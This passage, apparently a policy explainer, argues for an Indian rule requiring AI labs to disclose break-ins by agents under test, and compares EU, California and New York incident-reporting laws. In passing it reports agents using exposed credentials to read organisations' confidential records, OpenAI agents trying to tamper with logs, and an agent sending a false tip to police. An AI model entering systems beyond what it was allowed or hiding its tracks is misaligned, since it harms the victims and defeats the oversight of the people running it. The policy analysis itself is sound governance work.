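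Some experts want more than confidential reports to an agency. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* argues that AI incident reporting should be mandatory, transparent and open to the public. Reports to CERT-In would not automatically be public, because the government exempted the agency from most freedom-of-information requests in November 2023.

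Others have focused on the legal basis. The cyber lawyer Pavan Duggal said India needed a dedicated AI law because the Information Technology Act and the DPDP Act were inadequate for AI's risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *India needs a dedicated law on AI, existing framework not enough*. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) covers only the telecoms industry. Avinash Agarwal works for India's telecoms department, so at least one official had considered AI incident reporting before the breaches.

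The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, does not appear to have made a widely reported statement on disclosure by labs. It supported a court challenge to the 2022 Directions over privacy, so it might want affected people to be warned but object to giving CERT-In more power. The main opposition parties don't appear to have taken a prominent position either. No lab seems to have said publicly whether it would accept a disclosure rule in India.

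### The case for a binding rule

Nobody in India appears to have published a detailed case for or against a disclosure rule specifically for AI labs. Except where credited to named people, the arguments below are analysis based on the known incidents.

None of the affected organisations had noticed the agents, so none could change its exposed key or warn its customers until somebody told it. Better security would help, but Chhabra's point about valid credentials suggests that companies will continue to miss some intrusions, and a report from the lab may be their only warning of those.

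The lab's transcript may also show where the agent found the key and whether it used the same method on other organisations, which a victim cannot tell from its own logs. A disclosure rule could get that information to the people who need it, but only once the lab has found the right transcript.

Disclosing a break-in can be expensive for a lab, and staying silent may cost it nothing. Suppose reporting would cost $50,000 in legal fees and compensation, and the lab has a 5% chance of being caught if it stays silent. The expected cost of silence is $2,500. To make silence as expensive as reporting, the law would have to add a penalty of $950,000 for concealment, almost nine times the maximum fine for disobeying the 2022 Directions. If the chance of being caught were 50%, an extra penalty of $50,000 would be enough.

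These figures are invented and leave out the threat of prison and damage to the lab's reputation, which could matter far more to a large company. But they illustrate why a higher fine might achieve little if nobody can discover the break-in. Outside audits or whistleblower protections could make discovery more likely.

Labs consider more than money when deciding whether to disclose incidents. Several reported the Indian cases voluntarily, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour in September. They may have wanted to help, protect their reputations or release the information before it leaked. A binding rule would have the most effect on labs that are less willing to disclose. It would also reduce the advantage that a silent lab now has over an open competitor, so Gopalan's argument about equal rules is relevant here too.

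### Objections to a binding rule

A disclosure rule could encourage labs to look less closely for break-ins. If the duty to disclose begins only when a lab notices a break-in, the lab can avoid that duty by not searching its logs. Anthropic searched its transcripts voluntarily, and its lawyers might have urged a narrower search if every finding had carried a risk of prosecution.

The government could answer much of the objection by requiring labs to review their logs as well as report what they find, but officials would still have to judge whether a search was thorough. Searches under the voluntary system have not been consistently careful either, as the late discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic show.

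Too many reports could also overwhelm CERT-In, which handled more than two million cyber incidents in 2024 by the government's count. In May 2022, the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade group, objected that the new Directions covered routine events such as network scans, and that companies would have to send CERT-In large amounts of information that nobody was likely to follow up.

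A narrow rule should not cause that problem. Anthropic's large search found only four serious break-ins worldwide, so a rule covering only actual break-ins would add very few reports to CERT-In's two million incidents. A rule that covered every unintended action by an agent could add many more.

The time each investigation takes is a bigger concern. Even the outside investigators at OpenAI had time to study little more than one week of activity. CERT-In would need people who could do similar work, which strengthens the case for the experts Ravindran and Joshi want and for a functioning safety institute.

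As the security executives' advice suggests, a disclosure rule would also not stop companies from leaving their keys exposed, and criminals could use those keys even if every lab reported promptly. That is a good reason to improve security, but disclosure would still be useful because a lab's report can tell a company exactly which key to replace. If CERT-In described the mistake to other companies without naming the victim, they could check for it in their own systems.

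Some business leaders worry about the cost of regulation in general. Mangalwedhe fears that a broad law would burden startups. On 9 November George Kurian, the chief executive of the data storage company NetApp, called for harmonised global rules to simplify compliance, according to Rediff's *Why Harmonised AI Regulations Are Crucial For Global Business* (2026). A rule limited to organisations that test AI agents would spare most startups, which use models that others have already tested. Kurian's concern is harder to answer, because an agent could enter computers in several countries during one test run and trigger a different report in each. Without waiting for a global agreement, India could reduce the work by accepting reports in the format a lab uses elsewhere.

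### Would foreign labs comply or leave?

India may struggle to enforce a rule against a lab that has no staff or assets in the country, and the rule could drive away labs that have them. Foreign companies' reactions to the 2022 Directions provide some evidence about the second risk.

Apart from incident reporting, the Directions required virtual private network (VPN) providers to record their customers' names, addresses and other details and keep them for at least five years. Many people use VPNs for privacy, since sending internet traffic through another server can hide where it came from. In June 2022, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced that they would remove their servers from India. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had already said that providers unwilling to follow the rules could leave. CERT-In postponed the requirement by about three months but did not drop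 it.

The companies kept serving Indian customers. ExpressVPN, for example, used servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom to offer internet addresses that appeared to be in India. The government therefore lost some of its power over these companies without getting the records it wanted. A lab could similarly close its Indian office while its agents still reached Indian servers from abroad.

But the VPN companies left because of the requirement to keep customer records, not the duty to report incidents. Keeping those records would have undermined the privacy they were selling. Reporting break-ins would embarrass a lab and expose it to legal claims, but would not conflict with its product in the same way.

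The reaction to the six-hour reporting deadline is a better guide than the VPN case to how labs would respond. In May 2022, eleven business groups from several countries, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked CERT-In to change the Directions and proposed 72 hours instead. CERT-In kept the six-hour deadline, and no similar wave of departures followed. Labs with many paying customers in India would therefore probably lobby for a longer deadline and a narrower rule before they considered leaving. Departures like those in the VPN case are a greater risk if India demands that labs hand over extensive records about their users, which a rule on break-ins would not need.

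## What would a workable disclosure rule have to settle?

The Indian government has published no draft rule, so this section is analysis, not an account of its plans. Officials could borrow from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which already require AI labs to report some incidents, and from New York's RAISE Act, which will do so from 2027. Even if all three had been in force, none would clearly have required a lab to report the Indian break-ins, and none would have required anyone to tell India.

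Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, contains the reporting duty for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how labs can comply. Labs that don't sign it must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, but not this duty.

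California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite much of it to match California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

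### Which labs should the rule cover?

All three laws decide which labs to cover mainly by how much computing power the labs used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the EU threshold.

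A computing threshold makes sense in a law about catastrophes but suits break-ins poorly. The agents in the Indian cases used exposed credentials, which doesn't require the most powerful model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. India would do better to cover any organisation that tests AI agents on machines that could reach the internet. A startup would then have to check its logs, but it would have to file a report only if its agent got into someone else's system.

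The rule would also have to settle who reports when one organisation tests another's model. The definition of "person" in New York's law leaves out government bodies, so the law would not cover the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). India could place the main duty on whoever runs the agent and a backup duty on the model's developer once it learns of a break-in, and one report could satisfy both. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to make sure that somebody reported any Indian victim in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5.

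Finally, the rule has to define which breaches are connected to India. If it depended on where the computer was, it could miss an Indian hospital that rents a server in Singapore. Covering Indian organisations wherever they keep their data would include the hospital, although Parliament might have to authorise it. A lab can't always tell who is using a server, so the duty to disclose could begin when it has reason to think the user is an Indian organisation, and the lab could be required to make reasonable enquiries.

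### What event should trigger a report?

The AI Act requires labs to report a "serious incident". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the definition covers high-risk systems but not the duty on general-purpose models.

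California and New York use the term "critical safety incident". The version in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has four parts, which match California's:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
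- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

### Would a lab have had to report the Indian cases?

CERT-In reported that agents under test had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. It mentioned no death, injury or physical damage.

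On those facts, a lab would not have to file a report in California, or in New York even after its law takes effect. As far as anyone knows, the harm was far below the threshold, although the agents' behaviour resembled an autonomous cyberattack, which both states count as a possible cause of catastrophe. CERT-In also doesn't describe any agent deceiving its developer. The Hugging Face incident might have met the deception part of the definition, because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but only if their conduct also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

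The answer in the EU is less clear. Under the code, labs have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks. An agent using someone else's key to read confidential records could well qualify. But the code gives the AI Act's definitions precedence over its own wording, and the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. A lab could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms.

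The most relevant of those harms is a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, which could include data protection. But EU data protection law would not normally cover an American lab's agent reading an Indian shop's customer list. It might if the lab ran the test through an office in Europe. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. A cautious lab that had signed the code would probably report to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but a lab that chose not to report could reasonably defend that decision.

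| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 6 December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
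| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for the largest labs | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Report due on the Indian facts? | Arguable, to the AI Office | No | No |
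| Notice to CERT-In or the victim? | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The two states' 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn an "appropriate" authority with jurisdiction. In a much worse case, such as an agent disabling equipment in an Indian hospital, that authority might conceivably be the Indian police. But the event would first have to qualify as a critical safety incident, and reading records does not.

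### The cost of setting the trigger too high or too low

If India copied California's definition, cases like those in the October advisory would go unreported. An agent could copy the medical records of ten million people without triggering a report if nobody was hurt, property damage stayed below a billion dollars and the model did not deceive its developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises the law's threshold as too high.

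New York's lawmakers originally chose a lower threshold. Their first version covered a "safety incident", which could include a model acting autonomously in ways nobody had requested, if this was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the replaced bill on the New York State Senate website. That definition might have covered the Indian cases, but a lab could have argued that an agent using an exposed password to read sales records is poor evidence of such a risk.

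A trigger can also be so low that CERT-In could easily miss a report of a serious break-in among the minor ones. Suppose India required a report of every failed login by a test agent. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If one in 10,000 of them (an invented figure) contained a failed login at an Indian organisation, Anthropic would have to file 920 reports. At half an hour each, CERT-In would need 460 hours to read them, or more than eleven working weeks for one person.

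A better trigger would be successful access without the owner's permission. A lab would report when its agent got into a private system, read data the owner had not meant to publish, or changed or disrupted a system. The rule should state that a working password is not permission, since the agents in India had working credentials. It should exempt tests the owner has agreed to. It would not need a minimum number of records, because a single exposed key can open a whole database even if the agent reads only one row.

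This trigger would miss some important events. In Philadelphia, Claude used a public form, so it gained no unauthorised access. The same was true of the incomplete US visa applications. India could add a second trigger for false submissions to police, courts and other public bodies, perhaps with a longer deadline because such submissions leave no key exposed.

Failed attempts also provide useful information. For example, CERT-In would want to know if agents from three labs had all tried the same hospital's expired password. Under the EU code, a lab's report can include relevant data on "near misses", which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. India could ask labs for a quarterly summary of failed attempts to use other people's credentials. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large labs already have to send California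 summaries every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Those summaries cover a different subject, catastrophic risks from the labs' internal use of their models.

### When should the deadline start?

A reporting deadline that runs from the event is simple to calculate but often impossible to meet. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. A 72-hour deadline from the event would have passed about seven months before the company knew there was anything to report. A lab in that position has already broken the rule when it discovers the problem, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

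A deadline that runs from discovery avoids this, and all three foreign laws use some version of it. Labs could still delay discovery by not checking their transcripts, so India could add a separate deadline for reviewing them. If labs had to review each run within 30 days and report a break-in within 72 hours of finding it, CERT-In would hear about a 1 March intrusion by 3 April, assuming the review found it. The review would have to include runs that were supposed to be offline, because Anthropic's July cases occurred in such runs. A lab that reviewed its logs properly but missed a break-in should not be penalized for discovering it late.

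The rule also has to define "discovery." New York's deadline starts when a lab determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). California's law requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The difference can be large. Suppose an engineer sees strong signs of a break-in at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the lab confirms it on 12 March, and the harm is serious enough to qualify under all three laws.

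| Law | What starts the deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Reasonable belief, on 1 March | 09:00 on 4 March |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement, arguably on 1 March | 6 March |
| California | Discovery, arguably on 12 March | 27 March |

New York's approach would suit India best, because an exposed key remains usable while the lab investigates. Under that approach, an automated review could also start the deadline if the rule treated a reviewing model's conclusion as the lab's own. A crude first pass that only flags web addresses would not count.

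India could keep its six-hour deadline for a short warning that identifies the system and the key. The lab could supply the rest later, as CERT-In already allows. Under the EU code, a lab updates its initial report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. Any new rule would have to say how its deadlines fit with those in the 2022 Directions, or labs would face two different deadlines for the same event.

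### Who should receive the report?

CERT-In is the obvious choice to receive disclosures. It already handles reports of unauthorised access, and JSA (2026) notes that it can coordinate with Indian organisations and with its counterparts abroad. Coordination with foreign counterparts would help when one test run reaches computers in several countries.

The agency receiving disclosures would need staff who can interpret an agent's transcript. New York is creating a dedicated office and charging large developers for its costs. India could do something similar, though a fee would be hard to collect from a lab with no business in the country.

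If reports went only to CERT-In, nobody else in government might learn of a break-in that the agency was slow to act on, or one that came from its own experiments with Claude Mythos. New York's earlier text, as copied on Counsel Stack, would have sent reports to both the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. India could add a check by automatically copying reports to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, once the institute has the staff to read them.

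California also accepts reports from members of the public. A similar channel in India would let a contractor or an employee report an incident that a lab had decided not to disclose. It would be less useful to the affected organisations, since they usually don't know that anything has happened.

### What should a report contain?

California and New York require labs to disclose very little. Their reporting forms cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the lab's internal use of a model. A lab could complete the form without identifying the victim or the key its agent used.

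The EU code is more demanding. The initial report must cover the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence that it was involved, and what the lab has done or recommends that authorities do. A root-cause analysis can follow. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. India could start from this template, which would save labs some work.

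None of the three lists includes the date on which the lab discovered the incident. That is an odd omission in laws whose deadlines depend on it, because without that date a regulator can't check whether the report was on time. An Indian form should ask for at least:

- when the agent got in, when the lab found out, and when it told the victim
- which system the agent entered, and which credential or weakness it used
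- what it read, copied or changed, and whether the lab still holds a copy
- whether other runs used the same route
- who ran the test, and whose model it was

The first warning would need only the second item and a contact at the lab. The report should describe any personal data without reproducing it, so that the lab doesn't spread the records further.

The lab must also keep its evidence. The EU code requires labs to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, while India requires companies to keep ordinary logs for 180 days. For break-ins, India could require labs to keep the relevant transcript until CERT-In closes the case and restrict who can see the personal data in it.

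### What should stay confidential?

The victim's name and the details of an unrepaired weakness should stay confidential, at least at first. Publicly reporting that a hospital's key was still in a code repository, for example, would help criminals find and use it.

California and New York go further and exempt the reports themselves from their freedom-of-information laws. The public instead gets an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If a state received only one or two reports, officials might have to leave almost everything out of the summary to keep them anonymous.

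In India the bigger risk is too much secrecy, because the government has already exempted CERT-In from most freedom-of-information requests. A rule could require the agency to publish, within say 90 days, the number of cases, the three dates for each and the kind of data involved. The agency could name the lab once the victim had fixed the weakness, so that outsiders could see which labs found their own break-ins quickly.

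Labs will also worry that officials and victims might use a report against them. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which helps but does not give labs immunity. Parliament could go further and bar prosecutors from using a prompt, honest report as evidence of unauthorised access under section 66 of the Information Technology Act. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, since they pay for the clean-up whether or not the lab was honest.

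### Should the lab have to tell the affected organisation?

The biggest gap in the foreign laws is that none of them requires the lab to contact the victim. The EU code requires the lab to identify the victim in its report to the AI Office, and California and New York do not require even that. All three laws are designed to inform governments about dangerous models, but an Indian retailer with an exposed key needs to know which key to replace.

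A disclosure rule would have to settle whether a lab must tell CERT-In, the victim or both. If the lab told only CERT-In, the victim wouldn't be warned until an official passed the message on. A victim who heard only from the lab might not believe it, because an email from a stranger claiming that an AI model has entered your server, and asking you to get in touch about your passwords, looks like a scam. The lab might also have the wrong address. In July, Anthropic reached only two of the three organisations it tried to contact.

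It would be safer to require the lab to write to the organisation and CERT-In at the same time. Its message would include a reference number that the organisation could check with CERT-In. If the lab could not identify the owner or got no reply within a day, CERT-In would take over, perhaps through the cloud company that hosts the server. CERT-In could ask for a delay if a warning would disrupt a criminal investigation, but it should have to set an end date.

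The lab should not normally have to contact the organisation's customers. It may not know who they are, and searching the stolen records for their addresses would mean reading more of their data. The organisation is better placed to contact them, and from May 2027 the DPDP Act will require it to.

### How could India make a foreign lab comply?

The EU's power comes from its market. Its rules apply to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission can demand information, seek access to a model, order its recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be €300 million for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion. The maximum fine for disobeying India's 2022 Directions is about $109,000.

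The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a statement that names three contacts. India could require the same registration of labs that sell AI services to Indian users. CERT-In would then know whom to call, and a lab that hid a break-in would risk losing its registration. But suspending a popular chatbot would also hurt its Indian users, so the threat would be credible only for serious or repeated concealment, and a fine linked to turnover would be easier to use.

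The two American laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but they penalize only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. India's penalties should apply to labs of any size, with lower fines for small ones, because a small lab's agent can use an exposed key just as well as a large lab's.

The Indian government would still depend on help from abroad when a lab has no business in India. The New York office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", and the provision doesn't expressly limit these to American ones. California's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government and state agencies but no foreign authority, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

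However, sharing agreements would achieve little on their own, because neither state would have received a report about break-ins like India's. The same problem would arise if India let labs comply by sending it copies of the reports they file elsewhere. California and New York each allow something similar for federal rules, but only if those rules are at least roughly as strict as their own. India could accept foreign forms on the same condition, while keeping its own lower threshold for reporting. For labs beyond its reach, it could ask the American and British governments to require notice to foreign victims under their own laws. If the arrangement were reciprocal, it would also protect American and British organisations.
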